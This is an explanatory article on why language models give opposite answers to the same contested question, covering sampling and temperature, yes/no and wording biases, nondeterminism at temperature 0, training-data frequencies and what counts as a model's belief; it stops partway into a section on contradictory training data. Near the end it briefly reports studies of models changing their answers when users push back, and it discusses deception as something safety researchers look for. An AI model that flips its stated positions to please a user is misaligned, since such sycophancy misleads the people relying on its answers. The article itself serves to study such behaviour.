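# Why a language model gives opposite answers to the same contested question

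## What opposite answers can and cannot show

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

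Training shapes the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network massive amounts of varied data to produce a "base model" that can continue almost any text (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The model then receives a user's question as one turn of a dialogue and generates the reply of a character called the Assistant. The *persona selection model*, an account of chatbots by Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats post-training as an adjustment to how that character responds.

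### One question, a hundred samples

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree, whether about values, as with euthanasia, or about unsettled facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses "controversial" similarly, for topics on which people agree less widely than on others, so opposition to euthanasia is more controversial than opposition to murder.

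Suppose someone asks a model "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" 100 times in separate conversations, and it answers yes 60 times and no 40 times. Each answer is a sample from the model's answer distribution for that prompt, meaning the probabilities of its possible answers. The count only estimates these probabilities, and rather loosely, since any true probability of yes from about 50% to 69% would fit it at the usual 95% level. A single answer is much weaker evidence of the distribution because, as *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training models to put their uncertainty into words, points out, the same answer can come from a distribution concentrated on it or from one spread over several answers. From here on, we treat the 60/40 split as exact.

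The numbers are invented, and many real cases look different. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions in the role of a described person. They ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times, and in 57% of the combinations the answer never changed. Such unanimity is weak evidence that a model is one-sided, though. When they asked the same model directly to estimate how the public's answers were distributed, its estimate was much closer to the real survey than the pooled role-play answers were (a distance of 0.22 against 0.46, where 0 is a perfect match). So a model can have information about a disagreement that doesn't show up in its repeated answers.

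The 60/40 split is an inconsistency across samples, meaning that the model gives opposite answers to an identical prompt. Inconsistency across wordings means opposite answers to paraphrases, such as yes to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and no to the same question beginning "In your view". Inconsistency across contexts means opposite answers to the same question in different tasks, such as a multiple-choice item and an essay. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the value preferences inferred from short and long responses, and found that how well they matched depended on the number of arguments in the long response.

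Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. The definition matters when reading any percentage, because pooled answers don't show whether a model varies between wordings or between samples of the same wording. A pooled 60/40 split between yes and no could come from a model that splits 60/40 on each of ten wordings, or from one that always answers yes to six of them and always no to the other four. The first model is perfectly consistent across wordings but unstable across samples, and the second is the reverse.

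### Six ways to reach 60/40

The most direct explanation is data conflict, in which some training texts affirm a claim, others of the same kind deny it, and no cue distinguishes the two groups. A network trained to predict such texts does best by matching their frequencies, so if 60% affirm that euthanasia is acceptable, the model's probability of answering yes settles at 0.6.

If data diversity is the cause, by contrast, different kinds of text or speaker lean different ways, and cues in the prompt predict the answer. Anthropic says pretrained models can simulate many characters drawn from their data. A question without such cues leaves open which kind of character is replying. If the model gives equal weight to a kind that answers yes 90% of the time and a kind that answers yes 30% of the time, it again answers yes 60% of the time overall.

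A preference for one option is shallow if it does not carry over to related choices, other contexts or stronger reasons. Such a preference can be small. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative, so a 60/40 split gives ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A slight tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes could produce log-odds of this size, even though that tendency has nothing to do with euthanasia.

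The 0.6 might instead express calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if about 60% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.6 turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. This is easy to understand for the minimum wage but harder for euthanasia, because no later event will show which answer was right.

Internal conflict means that two processes inside the network push the output towards different answers at the same time. If one process adds 2.41 to the log-odds of yes and another subtracts 2.00, the net effect is to add 0.41, and the output looks the same as that of a network where a single process adds 0.41.

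Finally, the split may result from how the question was asked. "Euthanasia" can mean only a lethal injection at a patient's own request, or it can also include ending the life of someone who cannot consent. A model that took the word in the narrow sense in 60 samples and in the wide sense in 40 could answer firmly every time and still produce the split. Requiring a yes or no can also produce a split if the model's most probable answer without that restriction is "it depends".

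Ambiguity is hard to recognise from the answers alone. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) explains that a model can give varied answers under a single reading of a question, and that different readings can lead to the same answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found both problems in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Questions with several valid answers raised the measured uncertainty of correct responses, while on ambiguous questions the model often settled on an arbitrary reading and scored as confident.

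### Why counting answers cannot settle it

As constructed here, all six explanations give a 0.6 probability of yes, so the observed count is equally likely under each. The count therefore doesn't change the odds an observer gave the explanations beforehand. A million samples would establish the 0.6 to three decimal places but would still fit all six explanations.

A theorem by Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, makes part of this precise. Their subject is human annotators, the people whose choices between two options serve as training data. Each annotator belongs to some lasting type, and the response to a question is yes (+1), no (−1) or neither (0), where "neither" covers ties, refusals and abstentions. If the form allows only yes or no, a fair coin decides the "neither" cases. Three quantities describe the situation:

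- μ, the average response, which fixes the observed share of yes answers at (1 + μ)/2;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, meaning the variance between types in their average response;
- α, the share of responses that are really "neither".

Anonymous yes/no answers determine only μ. Any α and τ with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² fit the same data. If 60% of the answers are yes, μ is 0.2, so α can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.96 − α.

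Annotators behave very differently at the corners of that region. With τ and α both at 0, every annotator answers at random, with a 60% chance of yes. With τ at 0.96 and α at 0, 60% of annotators always answer yes and 40% always answer no. With α at 0.8 and τ at 0, every annotator has a 20% chance of a real yes and otherwise has no verdict. The fair coin turns half of those blanks into yes, which brings the total to 60%, and the rest into no, so none of the recorded noes expresses opposition.

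Saravanan and colleagues also show what extra data would distinguish the explanations. When the same annotator is asked twice, the biased coins give conflicting answers 48% of the time and the firm types never do. Allowing abstention shows where verdicts are missing. The result applies to a language model if "annotator" means whichever speaker or line of reasoning the model takes up in a given sample. It doesn't cover training data or processes inside the network, so for those explanations the argument depends on the constructions above. They are sufficient because one counterexample defeats the inference from a split to its explanation.

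### Cause, disposition and computation

The six explanations concern different things, so they don't all compete with one another. Data conflict and data diversity place the cause in the training texts. Shallow preference and calibrated uncertainty describe the model's disposition, meaning how it would answer related questions and how its answers would respond to context and evidence. Internal conflict describes the computation that produces the network's output. An artefact comes from the measurement, and it is the only explanation under which the split may be no evidence of how the model leans on euthanasia.

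Several of these descriptions can be true of the same model. Suppose the pretraining texts include both claims that euthanasia is acceptable and claims that it is not. Training on them might produce one process that makes "yes" more likely in response to the idea of personal autonomy, and another that makes "no" more likely in response to the idea that life is sacred. The model's net lean towards "yes" might then disappear when the question changes to assisted suicide. Such a model would have conflicting data, an internal conflict and a shallow preference.

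Evidence for one explanation therefore often does not rule out another. Finding contradictory texts in a corpus does not refute calibrated uncertainty, because one might hope that training on such texts produces a well-calibrated predictor. Finding them does not establish an internal conflict either, because a single process can store the fact that such texts affirm the claim 60% of the time and output a probability of 0.6, without any competing process.

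Explanations really compete only with others of the same kind. The data conflict and data diversity explanations differ on whether cues in the prompt predict the answer, though a large corpus probably contains some of each. If the 0.6 reflects calibrated uncertainty, it should change when good evidence arrives and match how often similar claims have turned out to be true, but if it reflects a shallow preference, it need not do either.

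### Reporting what a model believes or prefers

Someone who has seen only the 60/40 count might report that the model approves of euthanasia, that it has no view, or that it is 60% confident that euthanasia is acceptable. Each report assumes an explanation for the split. If the split comes from data diversity, all three are misleading, and the accurate report is that the model answers yes when writing as some kinds of speaker and no when writing as others.

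Researchers disagree about how much it takes to attribute a belief to a model. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) require only that the model endorse a claim, offer reasons for it and draw inferences from it. By that criterion, any one of the 60 yes answers or 40 no answers might count as a belief if the model went on to defend it. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

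Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose and test a more demanding standard. They consider "belief" a useful description if one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicts a model's answers to many different prompts about that case. They gave each model 16 prompts on 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening for kidney disease and forecasting the results of social science experiments. One number predicted the answers well for the most capable models, but much less well for weaker ones. All the cases depended on a fact that the model did not know, so the result does not extend to disputes about values.

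Their model also shows how a language model can hold a stable belief and still give split answers, in proportions that need not match its degree of belief. The log-odds of a yes are a + b × logit(z), where z is the degree of belief, logit(z) is its log-odds, and a and b are constants fitted for each prompt. If a = 0 and b = 4, answers shift from mostly no to mostly yes fairly sharply around z = 0.5, and a belief of about 0.525 yields 60% yes answers. Reporting that result as "60% confident" would confuse the frequency of an answer with the strength of the belief behind it.

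It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities was between passages rather than between repeated answers after the same passage. Conversations with the same model can therefore settle into different views, and a statement about "the model" averages over them.

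These distinctions matter outside philosophy because some of the behaviours that safety researchers look for, such as deception, are defined in terms of belief. To deceive someone is to mislead them knowingly. If a model answers yes to one user and no to another, neither answer is a lie unless it contradicts something the model believes, and the opposite answers alone give no reason to think that either does.

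The same problem applies to claims that a model is biased. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Jared Moore said that a model cannot really be called biased if its answers change when the question is rephrased or translated. He explained that calling a person biased implies they will act somewhat similarly in different circumstances, and nobody had established that for language models. His group found so much inconsistency on controversial topics that, he said, "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them".

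This is a valid warning against surveys that ask each question once, in one wording, but it is less convincing as evidence that a model doesn't favour one side. A model that tends to answer yes across thousands of wordings still gives its users more yeses than noes, even if it answers no to some wordings. And a model whose answers supported euthanasia in English and opposed it in Japanese would be inconsistent by Moore's measure, although users in each language would see a consistent opinion.

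## How sampling and wording produce opposite answers

### From logits to an answer

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model outputs a number called a logit. A higher logit means a more likely token, but logits are not probabilities, since they can be negative and don't add up to one. The softmax function converts them. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

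P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the prompt about euthanasia asks for a single word, and every token except "yes" and "no" has a negligible probability. Then only the gap between the two logits matters, and the formula reduces to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T))

A gap of 0.4 gives the 60/40 split at temperature 1. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

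| Temperature | Yes | No | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.43 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The network and its logits are the same in all four rows, so a flip rate (how often a model's answer changes) depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Rates measured at different temperatures therefore aren't directly comparable.

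The rate of disagreement also depends on how researchers measure it. If p is the probability of yes, two samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In the euthanasia example that is 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. For the same model, the share of answers that differ from the most common one is 40%. If researchers ask three times, at least one answer differs from the others 72% of the time, because the chance of three identical answers is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28.

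### What a few samples can establish

If a model answers yes in six of ten samples, the result is compatible with a true rate of yes anywhere from about 31% to 83% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method for proportions), so the model may usually say no. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of samples. With p near 0.6, it is about 15 percentage points for ten samples and 5 for a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

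Small samples can also hide a split. A model that answers no 10% of the time will give three yeses in a row 73% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. Many published studies use about this many repetitions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran 2,939 everyday moral dilemmas three times each on four models, and took 15 samples for a subset of 200. With that many dilemmas, the average rate of disagreement is quite precise, but three runs give little evidence of whether a model's answer to any particular dilemma is stable.

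### How one token can commit a long answer

A one-word answer involves a single random draw. In a longer answer, an early draw can change the probabilities of everything after it.

For example, suppose the model writes a paragraph before its verdict. In 60% of samples, the paragraph opens with the patient's autonomy, and 95% of those samples end in yes. In the other 40%, it opens with the protection of life, and 7.5% of those end in yes. The overall rate of yes is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.60, which matches the 60/40 split. Most of the split comes from the choice of opening, because by the time the model reaches the verdict, the probability of yes is already either 95% or 7.5%.

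Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such turning points in answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and called them forking tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They first generated one answer greedily. Then, at each token in that answer, they replaced it with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each alternative. These continuations show how the distribution of final answers changes as the text gets longer. The method takes around a million tokens per question, so they tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

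In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. At that token the model wrote "Mia", the first name of a different actress, and nearly all continuations then ended in the wrong answer. Less meaningful tokens sometimes changed the outcome too. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

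A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 43% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, in 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters of names, and in none of the questions about coin flips. None of these tasks involved a contested question.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, later took many more samples from two open 8-billion-parameter models, one of them trained to reason at length before answering. The distribution of answers seemed to jump constantly when they took few samples per position, but only a few sharp jumps remained when they took hundreds. The noise shrank roughly with the square root of the number of samples, as the standard error formula predicts. Most apparent turning points in a lightly sampled answer are therefore probably due to chance, though some are real. The questions were again multiple-choice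 exam items, and the answers were fairly short.

Deciding whom to interview for a job is closer to a contested question, since there is no answer key. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They ran each prompt 100 times and picked eight with varied answers, which averaged 46.3% yes. Because they selected these prompts for their variability, the figure doesn't show how often such decisions split. They then generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of the prompt and resampled from every sentence to measure how much the rate of yes answers changed once that sentence had appeared.

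Similar sentences had similar effects across different chains of reasoning. Statements that the applicant was overqualified pushed strongly towards no, and facts irrelevant to the job, such as being bilingual, often did too. If reasoning about euthanasia works the same way, an answer may depend on which considerations happen to come up, even though each pushes in a predictable direction. Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain is not enough to explain a model's decision, because other chains from the same prompt can lead to the opposite answer.

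### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still give different answers because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. A language model does a huge number of these additions for each token.

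Rounding causes variation only when the order of the additions changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with explaining why it changes. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the two requests may be processed in batches of different sizes and produce slightly different logits.

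Mixture-of-experts models can add another source of variation. Each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and each expert may have limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of experts for one user's token can therefore depend on other users' text in the same batch.

These differences are tiny, and usually the same token still has the highest logit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a small numerical change can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, after which the whole text may diverge. A logit gap of 0.4 would normally be wide enough to prevent this, so a one-word answer about euthanasia should stay at yes. A long answer contains many more near-ties, such as between two ways of starting a sentence. If one of them occurs at a forking token, the verdict can change even at temperature 0.

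Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draw. Engineers can instead use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving systems have begun to adopt such software, but the type and number of processors can also change a model's answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that many evaluations still treat greedy decoding as reproducible.

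### Stability and confidence

An answer is stable if it rarely changes when someone repeats the question under the same settings. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the answer. At temperature 0, a model with a logit gap of 0.4 in favor of yes and one with a gap of 4 will both answer yes every time. At temperature 1, the first answers yes 60% of the time and the second 98%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a model's answers more stable without changing its logits or the confidence they represent.

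It also matters where in the answer researchers measure confidence. In the question about the actress, Bigelow and colleagues estimated about 40% confidence at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. Both figures are accurate, but the last one takes for granted everything that the model has already written. For a contested question, a very high probability on the final "yes" may only mean that the preceding paragraph argued for yes. (Whether stable answers are more often correct is a separate question, about calibration.)

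### Asking for approval or opposition

Changing the wording changes the logits themselves. One simple check is to ask a question in two opposite forms. A model that approves of euthanasia should say yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used pairs of this kind to separate a model's position from its habits in answering. Let a be the probability of yes to "approve" and o the probability of yes to "oppose". For such a pair, Huang's formulas reduce to

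- stance = a − o
- pull towards yes = a + o − 1

Suppose a is 0.6. If o is 0.4, the stance is 0.2 and the pull is 0, so the model leans slightly in favour of euthanasia. If o is also 0.6, the stance is 0 and the pull is 0.2, so the model doesn't lean either way on euthanasia but tends slightly to say yes to both questions. Someone who asked only the first question would see the same 60/40 split in both cases.

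A model that leans towards yes might favour the word "yes", whichever option comes first, or agreement with whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these possibilities by reversing the order of the options and, in a further test, replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment put 20 moral dilemmas, including assisted dying, to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning and gave 1.35 million answers in total at temperature 1.

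All 23 configurations showed at least one of these biases, but in different forms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the last option.

The model's tendency to say no to both questions doesn't seem to reflect neutrality. A neutral person, who neither approves nor opposes, could reasonably say no to both, but should do so however the answers are labeled. With the labels A and B, the model had almost no tendency to reject both statements.

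OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse pattern. In the ordinary yes/no test without reasoning, its pull was only −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. With neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A bias towards the word "no" could have cancelled this out in the yes/no test, but the experiment doesn't prove that. A model can therefore pass the usual check of asking a question both ways round and still have a strong bias.

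These effects are easiest to see when the model is close to evenly split. Huang models the probability of endorsing an action as σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's stance, m is its sensitivity to framing, and s controls how gradually the answer shifts from no to yes. The sign is plus if the wording favors yes and minus if it favors no. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, changing the wording moves the probability from about 27% to 95% for a model with a weak stance of 0.1, but by less than one percentage point for a model with a strong stance of 0.8. The second model is just as sensitive to framing, but the test can't detect that sensitivity because the model's answers are already almost certain.

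### Asking what is correct or incorrect

Someone can neither approve nor oppose a policy, but an answer can't be both correct and incorrect. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave models several candidate answers to a question and asked which were correct, then separately asked which were incorrect. The models often contradicted themselves, for example by putting the same candidate in both groups. Ahn and Yin treat this as a third kind of inconsistency, distinct from the effects of random sampling and paraphrasing.

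Telling the effect of wording apart from random sampling takes repeated samples. Suppose a model calls "Euthanasia is acceptable" correct 60% of the time and, in separate conversations, calls "Euthanasia is not acceptable" incorrect 60% of the time. On average, these answers agree perfectly. Yet a single answer to each prompt will contradict the other 48% of the time, as often as two answers to the same prompt.

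Any test of wording needs a baseline for how often repeated answers to the same wording disagree. If the probability of yes is p for one wording and q for another, single answers to the two wordings will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Only disagreement above the baseline is evidence that the wording had an effect.

### Measuring consistency about values

Much early research on models' values used surveys with fixed answers. According to a summary by Moore and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that this work hadn't sufficiently checked whether its results were robust. They also found that a few models were fairly inconsistent across paraphrases of a question and between its multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

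Moore and colleagues ran a larger test the same year and reached a milder conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, counting translations. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, different questions on the same topic, languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

Their measure builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two answer distributions P and Q:

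D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a set of questions, Moore and colleagues found the distribution closest to all of the model's answer distributions, then averaged their divergences from it. A score of 0 means the answer distributions were identical. With two possible answers, the maximum is about 0.46, which occurs when a model switches from certain support to certain opposition.

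Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as people, both across paraphrases of a question and across different questions on the same topic. On the topic questions, 84 people had an average inconsistency score of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Meta's Llama 3. Another 81 people answered the paraphrases. Answers were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4, close to the maximum, for questions about euthanasia, but 0 for questions about women's rights. Some of this inconsistency may be legitimate, since someone can object to euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal without contradicting themselves.

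The comparison probably makes the models look too consistent relative to people. Moore and colleagues used answer probabilities for most models but had only the answers themselves for people, so any change of mind counted as a switch from complete certainty on one side to complete certainty on the other. A model that gave yes a probability of 0.6 for every paraphrase would score 0, a perfect result, even though two sampled answers would disagree 48% of the time. The study therefore measured how wording affected the answer distribution, but not the variation a user would see from asking twice.

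### Rates in studies from 2025 and 2026

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how models' answers varied when a question was repeated and when it was reworded. They used dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B chose one of five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was.

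The models gave different verdicts in 4–13% of cases when the same prompt was repeated. Small edits, such as altering an irrelevant detail, changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the forum's jargon removed, changed it 24.3% of the time. The retelling kept the facts but changed the apparent speaker and setting, so this effect isn't purely due to wording.

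The 4–13% range would probably be higher at temperature 1. If one token decides between two verdicts, a 90/10 split at temperature 0.4 becomes about 71/29 at temperature 1. Still, verdicts on the typical dilemma were much more stable than in the euthanasia example. On a measure of spread where 0 means always giving the same verdict and 1 means giving all five equally often, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3, the least stable model, averaged 0.157. A 60/40 split between two of the five verdicts would score 0.42.

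The format of the task had the largest effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three formats on 1,200 versions of the dilemmas: explanation before verdict, instructions in a separate system message, and no instructions, which left the model to give advice freely. The two structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three did so in 35.7% of cases.

Part of the disagreement with free advice may come from converting the advice into a verdict. Another model did the conversion, and when two people tried it on a sample of responses, they agreed on only 66.1% of them. The researchers also included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the study may have a larger share of difficult cases than usual. Neither problem is a good explanation for the difference between the structured formats, though the sampling could have exaggerated it.

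In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with politics. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models about each post with seven different prompts, at temperature 0. Five prompts were multiple-choice questions about matters such as agreement and support. The other two had the model write a reply to the post or a comment on it, and a separate model then classified what it wrote.

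The most detailed consistency analysis covered Google's Gemma 3 12B, which gave five multiple-choice answers for each of 2,000 posts. At least four of the five agreed for 73% of the posts. Among those posts, the model's reply and comment both matched the multiple-choice answer only 48.9% of the time, or for about 36% of all the posts.

Few of the mismatches seem to have been clear reversals, though. Two annotators examined three responses for each of 30 mismatches and found 22 weak or qualified opinions, nine complaints of missing context, five refusals and ten responses that missed the main point. The classifier mislabelled only three of the replies and comments in this sample, but in a separate check it mislabelled 4 of 35 replies and 7 of 35 comments. Counting mismatches can therefore overstate how often a model takes opposite sides.

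In medical ethics, answers were more stable. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave models cases in which two patients need the same scarce treatment and one has a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. They tested 19 configurations of 12 models, with ten separate conversations for each condition. Individual models often gave the same response in most trials.

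When asked who should get the treatment, models mostly preferred to decide at random, while most people chose the patient without the harmful habit. If the only options had been the two patients, the models' preference for chance might have looked like a split opinion. Wording also affected the models' answers. They were much less willing to say that a patient was "at fault" for missing out on a transplant than that the patient was "responsible". People showed no comparable difference.

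In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured whether models give the same facts to different people. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeated each request with 100 descriptions of the person asking, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 would mean identical. As a control, each model answered one question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same person.

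For twenty of the models, responses to different people varied more than repeated responses to the same person. For the other five, repeated responses varied at least as much, although a control with one topic and one person can't establish this firmly. Similarity scores also don't measure how many answers were opposites. Two responses might include different facts without contradicting each other, or contradict each other in nearly the same words.

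### Which patterns hold in newer models

For verdicts, there is fairly good evidence that controversy and instability are linked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous dilemmas, especially those where the model had blamed nobody. The less consistent a model was when asked about the same dilemma repeatedly, the more likely its verdict was to change after an edit (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model). *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenged models with arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, found more changes on moral disputes than on mathematics.

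The link between controversy and inconsistency is weaker when a model lists facts. In the study by Banyas and colleagues, responses about crime by illegal immigrants were the second most consistent of the 15 topics, and responses about housing costs were the least consistent. A controversial topic with a few widely quoted statistics may produce more consistent answers than an ordinary one with many facts to choose from.

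Moore and colleagues also found that base models were generally more consistent than the assistants developed from them, though Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. Newer evidence is mixed. Osman and colleagues compared three pairs of models across the five multiple-choice prompts and found that post-training raised agreement for Llama 3.1 8B from 56.9% to 61.7%, but lowered it for Gemma 3 12B from 60.8% to 49.5% and slightly for Qwen2.5 14B.

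Much of the decline came from neutral answers, which rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma. When the researchers excluded "neutral" and "not sure" answers, all three assistants were at least as consistent as their base models. So post-training may make a model more likely to avoid taking a side under some wordings, without making it more likely to take opposite sides under different wordings.

Among small models, larger ones aren't reliably more consistent. Osman and colleagues found that consistency improved steadily with size in DeepSeek's models, but Gemma was most consistent at 4 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 7 billion, and larger versions of both did worse. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

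Moore and colleagues observed that small models were sensitive to the order of the options, and Huang found the same in several leading models from 2025 and 2026. The direction varied. Google's models favoured the first option in the yes/no test, while Anthropic's, where the effect was sizeable, favoured the last. More reasoning changed the biases but didn't generally remove them. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind, but without reasoning the same model favoured particular words, positions and labels.

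Free text seems to be a better way to find out a model's position if the responses can be classified reliably. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the results, and the positions largely matched those from numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). The dilemmas were carefully written and offered two clear courses of action, which may be why classification was so much easier than in the studies of Reddit advice and political posts.

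Models are still difficult to rank by consistency. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested how eleven leading models responded when a user challenged their answers. The models that changed their answers most when the user stated an opposing opinion were largely different from those that changed them most when the user merely questioned the answer.

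## Contradictory claims in the training data

### Why the lowest loss is at 60/40

Suppose many texts in a corpus ask whether euthanasia is acceptable and then answer in one word. A fraction q of them say yes, and nothing before the answer indicates which word will follow. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives yes a probability of p, the average penalty, or expected loss, is

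L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = q. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this point is the minimum. If 60% of the texts say yes, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving yes a probability of 0.6.

The logarithm produces the split because it heavily penalizes near-certainty. With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. If training only counted correct guesses, the best strategy would be to say yes every time, which would be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing in proportion to the texts.

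Small errors raise the loss very little, though. At p = 0.7 the loss is 0.70, only about 0.02 above the minimum. Training therefore pushes the model strongly away from a one-sided answer but only weakly towards exactly 0.6, and the model may never learn a precise estimate for a question that comes up rarely.

The fraction q is also a share of texts rather than of people or independent opinions, so a model that matched its corpus perfectly could still be far from public opinion. An essay that appears on 500 websites counts 500 times unless the developers remove the duplicates. A single kind of publisher can supply much of the text in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, puts state media's share of web data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

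### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the network has enough capacity to learn a separate frequency for each question. A network with less capacity has to use one estimate for similar questions. Suppose 1,000 texts discuss euthanasia and 60% of them approve, while 3,000 discuss assisted suicide and 80% approve. A network that can't distinguish the two topics does best by predicting the pooled figure, 75%, for both.

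It also assumes that no cue distinguishes the texts that say yes from those that say no. If a cue exists, a model can lower its loss by learning it, and the overall fraction then matters only for prompts that lack the cue. Real disagreements often have such cues. In coverage of the Russia-Ukraine war, for example, Russian media emphasise who controls territory in practice, while Ukrainian media emphasise who holds it under international law. The language and the outlet help predict the claim, and part of the contradiction disappears once "control" has a precise meaning.

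Finally, the derivation assumes that training stops there. Post-training changes the probabilities again, and it can remove a split that pretraining produced.

### Do networks really match frequencies?

Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with mathematics problems, where contradictory texts are easy to generate and check. Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A network that matched these frequencies would assign half the probability to the correct solution.

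One version of the corpus contained random errors, and another contained coherent errors, where one false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type.

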